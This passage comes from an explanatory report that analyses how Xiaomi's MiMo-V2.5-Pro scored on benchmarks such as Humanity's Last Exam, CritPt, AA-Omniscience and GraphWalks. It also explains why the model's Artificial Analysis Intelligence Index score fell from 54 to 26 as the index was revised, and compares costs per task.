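Xiaomi reports 48.0% for MiMo-V2.5-Pro and lists GPT-5.4 at 58.7%, but the second number is almost certainly a mistake. OpenAI reports 52.1% for GPT-5.4 with tools. The column labels in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* show that the 58.7% belongs to GPT-5.4 Pro, which costs 12 times as much per token. With the right figure, MiMo-V2.5-Pro trails GPT-5.4 by 4.1 points instead of 10.7. The mistake was presumably an accident, since it made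 Xiaomi's own model look worse. It also suggests that Xiaomi copied at least this rival's score instead of running the test itself.

MiMo-V2.5-Pro probably also used tools to get the 48.0% that Xiaomi reported. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* includes the model, citing Xiaomi's model page, and the score Xiaomi listed beside the 48.0% was achieved with tools.

Tools make a big difference on this exam because a model can search for an obscure fact or write a program to do a long calculation. GPT-5.4 scores 12.3 points higher with them. The table combines figures from OpenAI, AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*, heise online's *GPT-5.4* and a results table for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that AlphaNeural reposted. The last column has the scores Artificial Analysis measured in April.

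| Model | Without tools | With tools | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 42.7% | 58.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 53.1% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 44% | 51.4% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.7% | 48.2% | 34–36% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | – | 48.0% | 34–36% |

(AI Stats doesn't label the Opus 4.6 score, but it must be with tools. The much newer Opus 4.8 gets only 49.8% without them.)

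Artificial Analysis evidently gave the models no tools. It states this only in its published method for a later version of the exam, but its 45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro is close to Gemini's published score without tools and well below the 51.4% with them. Its score for DeepSeek V4 Pro fits the same pattern. So the gap between Xiaomi's 48.0% and Artificial Analysis's 34–36% doesn't mean that either company measured badly. DeepSeek V4 Pro's published scores differ by 10.5 points depending on whether it had tools.

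The two companies may also have used different questions. Artificial Analysis uses only the 2,158 questions without images. MiMo-V2.5-Pro can't read images, so Xiaomi may have done the same, while the closed models' makers may have used all 2,500. With about 2,000 questions, the standard error is around one point, so a four-point gap is unlikely to be due to luck, but better search tools at OpenAI could explain it.

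MiMo-V2.5-Pro was 3.4 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools but 9 to 11 points behind without them. Search probably helps most when a model doesn't already know the facts. It can also let a model look up the exam's answers, because the questions are public and the answers are on the internet. On a different test of web search, OpenAI blocks websites that contain the answers. Xiaomi has not said whether it did this for Humanity's Last Exam. The scores without tools, where the gap is larger, are therefore the better guide to what the models themselves can do.

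It has since grown. By the autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 61.4%, in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*. Even a perfect score would have a fairly narrow meaning, since Phan and colleagues say it would suggest expert-level ability on academic questions with definite answers.

### Research physics

CritPt is a set of unpublished physics problems at the level of a research project. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) introduced it as an expert-designed test of whether models can do the reasoning that frontier research requires. Answers can be numbers, formulas or Python functions, so models can't guess from a list of options. Artificial Analysis runs 70 problems five times each. The model works out its answer, then rewrites it in the format required by the CritPt team's grading server.

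The three open-weight models scored 4–12%, an average of three to eight problems out of 70. GPT-5.5 scored 27%, an average of 19 problems. Artificial Analysis's summary doesn't give MiMo-V2.5-Pro's score, but DeepSeek V4 Pro was probably at or near the top of the range, since the GLM-5.2 table lists it at 12.9%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the April rivals, scored 17.7% in the same table, only three or four problems more than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On such a small test, that gap could be luck. A model at the bottom of the open-weight range would be nine or ten problems behind Gemini, which is harder to attribute to luck.

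Scores this low are better evidence of what models couldn't do in April than of how useful a model was. They also went out of date quickly. When the CritPt team released a corrected version later in 2026, seven leading models each solved the same 30 problems in all five attempts, and Artificial Analysis now counts only the other 40 towards its composite score. The corrected version lets models run code, so its scores aren't comparable with April's.

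### Knowing facts and knowing when not to answer

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, 2025) is designed to measure how much a model knows and how often it makes something up. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models get no tools and are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

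One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The score is

score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *n*

where *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *n* the number of questions. It runs from −100 to 100. A model that declines every question gets 0, and so does one that is right and wrong equally often.

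A model can therefore answer more questions correctly than another and still score lower. In the original results, GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.1 answered 36%. But GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, a share that Jackson and colleagues call the hallucination rate. GPT-5's score works out at about −10, while Opus 4.1 scored +4.8, the best of any model at the time.

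| Model | AA-Omniscience score | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +33 | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +26 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | +20 | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +14 | March 2026 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +6 | April 2026 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | +4 | April 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −10 | April 2026 |

Opus 4.6's score comes from an earlier Artificial Analysis article, but it should still be comparable because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored +33 in both months. With 6,000 questions, the standard error is about one point, so MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Kimi K2.6 are nearly tied, while the ten-point gap to Opus 4.6 is too large to be sampling error.

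MiMo-V2.5-Pro's score of +4 is barely better than it would have got by declining to answer every question. Its predecessor, MiMo-V2-Pro, scored +5 with a hallucination rate of 30%, down from 48% for the older and smaller MiMo-V2-Flash. MiMo-V2-Pro's score and hallucination rate together imply that it answered about 27% of the questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, and declined or was only partly right on the other half.

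If MiMo-V2.5-Pro also knows about 27% of the answers, as its nearly identical score suggests, it would score only about +27 even if it never guessed wrong, still below Gemini 3.1 Pro's +33. In that case, Gemini must know more facts. The scores alone don't show whether Opus 4.6, at +14, knew more than MiMo-V2.5-Pro or guessed less.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored −10 mostly because it guessed. Artificial Analysis found that it hallucinated significantly more than the other open-weight models. It may well have as much factual knowledge as MiMo-V2.5-Pro or more, but it is more likely to give a confident wrong answer to an obscure question.

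This matters less for an agent that can search the web, because it can look up facts such as the heating value of coke. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and few hallucinations may suit such work, since they can identify when a search is needed. They add that a model still needs some background knowledge to search well, for instance to recognise what an acronym stands for.

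### The base models of MiMo-V2.5-Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Xiaomi's model card provides some direct evidence that DeepSeek's model has more factual knowledge. It compares the base models, the raw versions that later training turns into finished products.

| Test | What it covers | MiMo-V2.5-Pro base | DeepSeek V4 Pro base |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | academic knowledge | 68.5 | 73.5 |
| TriviaQA | general facts | 81.3 | 85.6 |
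| MATH | competition mathematics | 86.2 | 64.5 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 99.6 | 92.6 |

The card has scores for both MiMo-V2.5-Pro and DeepSeek on 12 tests, and each model scores higher on six. DeepSeek's six are mainly knowledge tests, including two Chinese exams. That is unsurprising, since DeepSeek is the larger model and larger models can usually store more facts.

Xiaomi's 22-point lead on MATH may not reflect a general advantage in mathematics. The Pro base model also beats Xiaomi's smaller MiMo-V2.5 by at least 16 points on both MATH and GSM8K, but the two are practically tied on problems from AIME, a harder contest, with 37.3 and 36.9. A model that was much better at mathematics overall should be ahead there too. The Pro model may have done better on MATH and GSM8K because its training included more similar problems. The DeepSeek scores may also come from a different setup,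 since DeepSeek's column is blank for several tests that Xiaomi ran on its own models.

Even a fair comparison of base models would be a poor guide to the finished products. A base model mostly continues text, so testers show it a few solved examples (four for MATH) before the question, and it answers in the same style. The finished models think for thousands of tokens before answering, which they learn to do largely in later training. DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model got about a third of the MATH problems wrong, yet the finished model scores 95.2% on the February 2026 round of HMMT, a difficult student contest, according to the GLM-5.2 table.

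Xiaomi's coding scores changed just as much. Its base model scored 35.7 on SWE-bench without an agent, and the finished MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 78.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

Factual knowledge carries over better from the base model to the finished one, because later training adds relatively few facts. But later training also affects how willing a model is to guess, which is probably why DeepSeek V4 Pro leads on TriviaQA as a base model but finishes 14 points behind MiMo-V2.5-Pro on AA-Omniscience.

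### Following links across a million tokens

GraphWalks is a test from OpenAI that fills the prompt with a long list of one-way links between nodes. Suppose the list is

A→B, A→C, C→B, B→D, C→E, F→E

One kind of question asks for the parents of a node, which are all the nodes that link to it. The parents of E are C and F. The other kind asks for a breadth-first search, or BFS, which finds the nodes at an exact distance from a starting point. The nodes two steps from A are D and E. B doesn't count because A links to it directly, even though A→C→B also reaches it in two steps.

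In the real test, the nodes have meaningless hexadecimal names, and the list can fill a million tokens. To find a node's parents, the model has to spot every mention of its name. A breadth-first search is usually harder on a long list because each step depends on the one before, so if the model misses a link, it can also miss everything beyond it.

| Model | Input length in tokens | BFS | Parents |
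|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 512,000 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1 million | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1 million | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | up to 128,000 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 256,000 to 1 million | 0.21 | 0.32 |

This is a big improvement on MiMo-V2-Pro, whose performance fell rapidly beyond 128,000 tokens. It also suggests that Xiaomi's memory-saving design doesn't ruin performance on long inputs, even though the design relies on just ten layers to make nearly all the connections between distant parts of the text.

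MiMo-V2.5-Pro also seems to be ahead of GPT-5.4 on long inputs. OpenAI's figures are averages over a range of input lengths, and scores normally fall as inputs get longer. Even at the top of that range, MiMo-V2.5-Pro beats GPT-5.4's average by 16 points on BFS questions and 30 on parents questions.

The size of that lead is uncertain. Xiaomi applied corrections that Anthropic had described to the test, and OpenAI mentions none for GPT-5.4. If the corrections stopped right answers from being marked wrong, they would raise Xiaomi's scores and not OpenAI's. Each company also tested only its own models. OpenAI still called its support for a million tokens in Codex experimental.

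A score of 0.37 is also not very good in absolute terms. MiMo-V2.5-Pro is likely to miss some connections in a million tokens of code or contracts, and the results at 512,000 tokens are a good reason to keep inputs shorter. Shorter inputs are also cheaper. Xiaomi doubles its price per token for inputs above 256,000 tokens, so a single million-token request costs about $2.

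## Where did Artificial Analysis rank it, and why did its score fall from 54 to 26?

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis scored MiMo-V2.5-Pro 54 on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. That tied it with Kimi K2.6 for first place among open-weight models and put it about three points behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By September its score was 26, mainly because Artificial Analysis had replaced easier tests with harder ones. The model had not changed, but it lost a little ground to its rivals when DeepSeek V4 Pro overtook it in June.

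### Who runs the index

Artificial Analysis tests AI models and the services that host them. Developers and business customers watch its rankings closely, according to VentureBeat.

*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, discloses that its founder, Andrew Ng, has invested in Artificial Analysis. The firm also sells licences to republish its data. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had helped Google DeepMind, one of the developers it ranks, launch a benchmark. None of this gives it an obvious reason to favour or disfavour Xiaomi.

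### What goes into the score

Each test in the index gives a result between 0 and 100, and the index is the weighted average:

index = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *s* is a model's result on a test and *w* is that test's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. Elo ratings aren't percentages, so Artificial Analysis converts them by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. This turns MiMo-V2.5-Pro's April rating of 1577 on GDPval-AA, the test of office work, into 54%.

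Version 4.0, which was current when Xiaomi released the model, had ten tests in four equally weighted categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. The table shows how many of the 100 points each test was worth in that version and three later ones.

| Test | What the model does | v4.0 | v4.1 | v4.3 | v5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | produces office documents | 16.7 | 20 | 10 | – |
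| τ²-Bench Telecom, then τ³-Banking | handles customer support | 8.3 | 14 | – | – |
| AA-Briefcase | works on long business projects | – | – | 15 | 15 |
| AutomationBench-AA | works across business apps | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench (Hard, then 2.1, then 4.0) | works in a terminal | 16.7 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| SciCode | writes scientific programs | 8.3 | 8 | 10 | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | changes open-source software | – | – | – | 15 |
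| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | recalls facts | 6.25 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | avoids wrong guesses | 6.25 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, then HLE-Diamond | answers expert questions | 12.5 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| CritPt | solves research physics problems | 6.25 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | answers graduate science questions | 6.25 | 6 | – | – |
| AA-LCR | reasons over long documents | 6.25 | 6 | 5 | – |
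| IFBench | follows detailed instructions | 6.25 | – | – | – |
| GDP.pdf | answers questions about long PDFs | – | – | 10 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | does scientific work in a terminal | – | – | – | 15 |

The equal category weights and the two AA-Omniscience weights for v4.0 come from VentureBeat. The other weights in that column are estimates that fit the published results for Claude Opus 4.6. For example, Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort)* (2026) lists 46.2% on Terminal-Bench Hard, 51.9% on SciCode and 48.1 on Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Index. Counting Terminal-Bench Hard twice as much as SciCode gives 48.1. With the estimated weights, the full set of results also adds up to about 53, Opus 4.6's overall score.

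Artificial Analysis estimates that the 95% confidence interval for an index score is less than ±1%, based on running certain models more than ten times. If 1% means one index point, the difference between two models' scores could be off by about 1.4 points.

That doesn't include the error from the choice of tasks. Terminal-Bench Hard has 44 tasks in the index, so a score of 45% has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. The benchmark makes up a sixth of the index, so it alone contributes a standard error of 1.25 index points. Some of this error cancels out when two models attempt the same tasks, but a lead of one or two points on the index is still weak evidence that one model is better.

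### The ranking in April 2026

On 30 April, Artificial Analysis listed MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Kimi K2.6 at 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. The top ten open-weight models all came from Chinese laboratories. GPT-5.5 led overall with 60, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 with 57 each. The best open-weight models therefore trailed the best closed model by 6 points, compared with about 13 a year earlier.

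MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard from 7 June, gives the scores to one decimal place. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 57.2, GPT-5.4 56.8, MiMo-V2.5-Pro 53.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 51.5. Opus 4.6 isn't on that list, but another copy of the data, *Claude Opus 4.6 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort)*, lists it at 52.9, which rounds to the 53 that Dataconomy recorded on 10 April.

MiMo-V2.5-Pro was 0.9 points ahead of Opus 4.6, which is within the margin of error. Opus 4.6 had been the overall leader in February, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026), but it scored only 53.1% on IFBench, about five points less than the model it replaced. A rival that scored 68% on IFBench would gain 0.9 index points on Opus 4.6 from that test alone, as much as MiMo-V2.5-Pro's lead. It is hard to see such a lead as a sign of a better model, especially since Artificial Analysis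 dropped IFBench in June because the test no longer separated the leading models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 3.4-point lead over MiMo-V2.5-Pro and GPT-5.4's 3.0-point lead are more convincing. Gemini's is more surprising because it did so badly on GDPval-AA. Its rating of 1314 converts to 41%, which would have put it about two index points behind MiMo-V2.5-Pro on that test, so it must have been more than five points ahead on the other nine combined. Terminal-Bench Hard and Humanity's Last Exam account for about half of that. The overall ranking would have misled someone who mostly wants spreadsheets and slide decks.

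Opus 4.6 and the open-weight models were closer on coding than their overall scores suggest. On Terminal-Bench Hard, which makes up two-thirds of the Coding Index, Opus 4.6 scored 46% at maximum effort, while the three leading open-weight models scored 43–46%. Oddly, Opus 4.6 did better without extended thinking, at 49%. The three-point spread among the open-weight models accounts for only about two points on the Coding Index, so any larger gap between MiMo-V2.5-Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro would have to come from SciCode.

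### How harder tests lower every score

Suppose an index is the plain average of three tests, and its owner replaces the easiest one.

| | Easy test | Office test | Terminal test | Old index | Hard test | New index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96 | 60 | 54 | 70 | 12 | 42 |
| Model B | 84 | 60 | 60 | 68 | 24 | 48 |

The new index averages the hard test with the same office and terminal results as before. Model A falls from 70 to 42 and Model B from 68 to 48, although neither model has changed. Model B now ranks above Model A because Model A's lead came from the easy test and Model B is better at the hard one.

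Changing the weights can have a similar effect without any new tests. If the terminal test counted for half of the old index and the other two for a quarter each, both models would score 66.

Artificial Analysis had already caused a similar drop in January 2026, when version 4.0 of its index replaced three tests that leading models had nearly mastered: MMLU-Pro, the AIME 2025 competition problems and the LiveCodeBench programming test. The change lowered top scores from 73 to about 50.

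### Scores by version

The table below gives each model's score with reasoning, at maximum effort where the model has that setting (xhigh for GPT-5.5). A dash means there is no published score to compare. Xiaomi's April comparison did not include Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, or Claude Sonnet 4.6, but both help show what happened on the later versions.

| Model | v4.0 (April) | v4.1 (June) | v4.1.1 (August) | v4.3 (September) |
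|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 46 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 57 | – | – | – |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 | 43 | 26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April version) | 52 | 44 | 45 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | – | 30 |

Scores can be compared fairly only within a column. On v4.0, MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 32 points higher than DeepSeek V3 0324, an open-weight model from March 2025 that scored 22. Comparing that 22 with MiMo-V2.5-Pro's 26 on v4.3 would wrongly suggest that a year of progress had added only four points.

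Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index that is better suited to comparisons over time. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test takers at the same time. This can put models on one scale even if they took different tests.

### From 54 to 42 in June

In version 4.1 of its index, launched on 16 June, Artificial Analysis removed IFBench and replaced three other tests with newer versions: Terminal-Bench Hard with Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ²-Bench Telecom with τ³-Banking, and the first GDPval-AA with GDPval-AA v2. Agent tasks rose from 25% to 34% of the index.

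The old customer-support test, τ²-Bench Telecom, was easy to score well on. Opus 4.6 scored 92.1%, earning almost all of the 8.3 points available. The replacement was harder and worth 14 points.

MiMo-V2.5-Pro's GDPval-AA rating reportedly dropped by about 300, mostly because v2 uses a different scale rather than because it is more difficult. With the conversion formula and a weight of 20%, that drop accounts for about three of the 12 index points the model lost.

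Other April models fell by similar amounts. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 each lost 11 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost eight. MiMo-V2.5-Pro stayed roughly as far behind Gemini as before and was one point behind Kimi K2.6, too small a gap to separate them. The main change was against DeepSeek V4 Pro, which MiMo-V2.5-Pro had led by about two points and now trailed by two.

A four-point swing is larger than chance variation between runs would normally produce. DeepSeek V4 Pro may have been better at the new agent tasks, but the new scoring weights also helped it. AA-Omniscience's accuracy and non-hallucination scores had equal weight in v4.0, but accuracy counted twice as much in v4.1, which helps a model that guesses often, like DeepSeek's.

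Suppose MiMo-V2.5-Pro answers 27% of the questions correctly, as its predecessor did, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answers 40% correctly. Given their AA-Omniscience scores of +4 and −10, this test would have given MiMo-V2.5-Pro an advantage over DeepSeek of roughly 2.4 index points in v4.0, but only about 1.0 in v4.1. That would explain a third of the swing, even though neither model's answers changed. A user who cares a lot about avoiding invented facts might reasonably prefer the old weights.

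The gap to GPT-5.5 changed far more, from six points to 13, because GPT-5.5 lost only five points when the tests became harder. In April, Artificial Analysis had used the six-point gap to measure how close open-weight models were to the best closed ones. The June results suggest that the gap was that small partly because every good model did well on some of the tests.

### From 43 to 26 in September

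In August, version 4.1.1 introduced new grading models and corrected τ³-Banking. Artificial Analysis found that most models' scores changed by less than a point. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro* lists DeepSeek at 45 and MiMo at 43, so DeepSeek kept its two-point lead.

Two bigger updates followed in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.2 on 4 September, adding AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and removing GPQA Diamond. Later that month, version 4.3 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0, and τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, a test from the software company Zapier. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* lists MiMo-V2.5-Pro's v4.3 score as 26. The model has no published v4.2 score, so it is unclear how much of the 17-point fall came from each update.

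Replacing GPQA Diamond with GDP.pdf shows why scores fell so far. GPQA Diamond was worth six points, and a model that scored 90% on it, as Opus 4.6 did, got 5.4 of them. GDP.pdf was worth ten points, but the best model at launch, GPT-6 Astra, scored 33.2% and got only 3.3.

GDP.pdf is so hard partly because a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion, which means that mostly right answers can still produce a low score. The benchmark has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents, with about 13 criteria per task. If the criteria were independent, a model with a 90% chance of meeting each one would pass only about a quarter of the tasks.

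AA-Briefcase, which has the largest weight of any test in v4.3, gives low percentages for a different reason. Its 91 tasks are set in business projects that run for several weeks, and the agent has to find what it needs among thousands of emails, spreadsheets, transcripts and other files. Models are scored with an Elo rating, with GPT-5.5 at medium effort fixed at 1000. The conversion formula turns a rating of 1000 into 25%, so even a model that matches GPT-5.5 at medium effort would get less than four of the test's 15 points. A model would need a rating of 2500 to get all 15.

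Both additions may also put MiMo-V2.5-Pro at a disadvantage because it reads only text. In GDP.pdf, models that accept images receive images of the pages as well as the extracted text, which must help with charts and complicated tables. In AA-Briefcase, as in GDPval-AA, text-only models can't view the documents they produce, and part of the rating depends on how professional those documents look. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this lowers text-only models' scores.

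Version 4.3 also gave much more weight to tests with private questions or answers, which Artificial Analysis says made up 45% of the index, up from 40% in v4.2 and about 20% in v4.1. The fall in score isn't good evidence that Xiaomi tuned its model to well-known public benchmarks. Such tuning would make the score fall when more tests are private, but the new tests were also harder, and one would expect the same fall from difficulty alone. Some of the hardest, including GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench 4.0, were public.

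### How much ground did it lose?

Claude Opus 5 is the best check on the September fall because it has scores from before and after it. Opus 5 dropped 12 points, from 63 to 51, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro dropped 17, from 43 to 26. The harder tests therefore lowered both scores and widened the gap between the two models from 20 points to 25. The same thing had happened with GPT-5.5 in June.

It is harder to tell whether MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost more ground to the April rivals. Artificial Analysis lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 36 on v4.3, ten points ahead of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, but that score is for the version DeepSeek released on 13 August. The preview in Xiaomi's comparison might score differently.

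Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same generation as Opus 4.6, is the closest substitute for the missing rivals. It scored 30 on v4.3, four points above MiMo-V2.5-Pro, so it would be a little surprising if Opus 4.6 had done worse than MiMo-V2.5-Pro on the same tests. But Opus 4.6 doesn't always beat Sonnet 4.6, which had the higher rating on the first version of GDPval-AA in late April.

MiMo-V2.5-Pro had also lost first place among open-weight models before any of the tests changed. On the v4.0 list from 7 June, the new MiniMax M3 scored 54.7 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 53.8. By September, newer models scored far higher than MiMo-V2.5-Pro. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 led the open-weight models on v4.3, and GLM-5.3 Flash was third with 42. All of these models are Chinese. In mid-October, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL became the leading American open-weight model with a score of 26, the same as MiMo-V2.5-Pro's.

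Versions 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 changed the judges for the office tests and the method for fitting ratings, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro still scored 26 on v4.3.2. Version 5.0 followed in October. It included the new coding and science tests in its weighting and left out GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR and the original Humanity's Last Exam.

MiMo-V2.5-Pro has no score on version 5. Artificial Analysis now lists it as deprecated and recommends its successor, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have no current score either, which is normal for older models. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, found v5.0 totals for 15 of his 110 entries in early November, although 87 of them had a page at Artificial Analysis.

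### Scores without reasoning

All the scores so far are for models that reason before answering. Artificial Analysis lists the same models separately with reasoning turned off. Opus 4.6's lower score in the table comes from Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Non-reasoning, High Effort)* (2026).

| Model | Version | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | v4.0 | 53 | 46 |
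| DeepSeek V4 Pro | v4.1.1 | 45 | 32 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | v4.1.1 | 43 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | v4.3 | 30 | 25 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | v4.3 | 26 | 18 |

On v4.3, Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning scored only one point below MiMo-V2.5-Pro with reasoning. MiMo-V2.5-Pro loses eight points without reasoning, while Sonnet loses five. GDPval-AA showed a similar difference between MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Opus 4.6. Reducing DeepSeek V4 Pro's effort from maximum to high lowers its score by only one point, so most of the benefit comes from having some reasoning.

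Some of the scores without reasoning may be estimates. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Qwen3.5 397B A17B* gives no running cost for MiMo-V2.5-Pro without reasoning, which suggests that the firm had not run the whole index in that mode. The same comparison gives Qwen3.5 397B a score of 21 without reasoning and 18 with it, which would be strange if both were measured. It also gives no cost for the higher score.

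### Cost per task

On v4.3 of the index, MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored four points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort but cost about one-fiftieth as much per task ($0.05 compared with $2.49).

To get this figure, Artificial Analysis adds up what a model's tokens cost on each test, divides by the number of tasks and averages the results with the index weights:

cost per task = *w*₁*C*₁/*n*₁ + *w*₂*C*₂/*n*₂ + …

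*C* is the cost of running a test and *n* is its number of tasks. Long agent tasks use far more tokens than exam questions, so they account for most of the total. The figure is a better guide to real spending than the price per token because it rises when a model produces long reasoning or takes many steps.

Prices per token explain only part of the difference. Artificial Analysis calculates a blended price by assuming that 70% of tokens are repeated input, 20% new input and 10% output. This comes to $2.30 per million tokens for Sonnet 4.6 and about $0.18 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a ratio of 13 to 1. The rest of the difference presumably comes from Sonnet using more tokens and from Xiaomi's very low price for repeated input, which makes up most of an agent's tokens. Sonnet 4.6 was also the slowest of the leading models in June, at 13.5 minutes per task, which Artificial Analysis attributed to how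 much it writes.

The $0.05 reflects price cuts that Xiaomi made after the launch. The price per million tokens fell from $1 to $0.435 for input, from $3 to $0.87 for output and from $0.20 to $0.0036 for repeated input. At the original prices, a task would have cost at least twice as much, and probably much more, so the cost advantage was larger in September than it was for Xiaomi's first customers. In April, Artificial Analysis described the three leading open-weight models as offering comparable intelligence to the closed ones at between a half and a sixth of the price.

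Not all open-weights models are this cheap to run. On v4.3.2, Qwen3.5 397B with reasoning cost $0.47 per task, nine times as much as MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and scored eight points lower. Running the whole index cost $941 for Qwen3.5 and $138 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

DeepSeek is a tougher competitor on cost. On v4.1.1, MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 43 at $0.03 per task, nearly tying the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro at high effort, which scored 44 at $0.04. But DeepSeek's updated V4 Flash, released at the end of July, scored 50. It also cost slightly less than MiMo-V2.5-Pro, at roughly $0.028 per task in a chart that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced.

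MiMo-V2.5-Pro nevertheless appeared on the v4.3 cost frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both score and cost. The frontier also included GLM-5.3 Flash, which scored 42 for $0.25 per task (five times MiMo-V2.5-Pro's cost), and Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 53 for $7.63.

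## Do other and later tests agree?

Other and later tests only partly agree. DeepSWE, a test of long coding tasks, came out a month after MiMo-V2.5-Pro. GPT-5.4 solved 56% of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 28%, MiMo-V2.5-Pro 19%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 8%. The five models' scores were closer on two benchmarks of shorter agent tasks. In Xiaomi's own results from October 2026, MiMo-V2.5-Pro is far behind the newest models, but on coding most of that gap comes from its rivals' progress since April.

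### The Vals Index

Vals AI weights its tests by how much each industry contributes to the US economy. Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) gives the formula as

index = (8.0 × finance + 5.6 × coding + 1.2 × legal + 0.5 × tax) / 15.3

where each number is the sector's approximate percentage of US GDP. The finance tests include building financial models in Excel. The coding tests include making a web app and moving programs from one language to another. Six of the eight tests are private.

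On 24 October 2026, Vals AI's page on MiMo-V2.5-Pro listed it at 33.84%, 40th of 45 models. It had done much better around June, when Vals AI announced that it ranked sixth among open-weight models, just below the smaller MiMo-V2.5. Vals AI's *MiMo V2.5* lists the smaller model at 51.57%, 15th of 27, so MiMo-V2.5-Pro probably scored about 50% then.

The index changed a lot in between. In June it covered only finance and coding. Vals AI added legal work and code migration in August. In September it added tax and replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the much harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. Terminal-Bench makes up a third of the coding score and about 12% of the whole index. Xiaomi reports that MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 65.2% on version 2.1 and 1.5% on version 4.0. If Vals AI got similar results, that replacement alone would lower the model's index score by almost eight points.

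Vals AI's November ranking includes none of MiMo-V2.5-Pro's April rivals, so its low rank there doesn't show that it was worse than them. The DeepSeek V4 Pro on that list (50.81%) is the August version. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking)* has a headline accuracy of 75.21%, but this seems to be an average over other tests, so it isn't comparable with 33.84%.

MiMo-V2.5-Pro's long running time, 34.5 minutes per test, also probably doesn't explain its rank. The formula ignores speed. A slow model could run out of time on some tasks, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 86 minutes and still came second in November. The settings also look fair, since Vals AI used Xiaomi's own API and let the model write up to 128,000 tokens, the most it allows.

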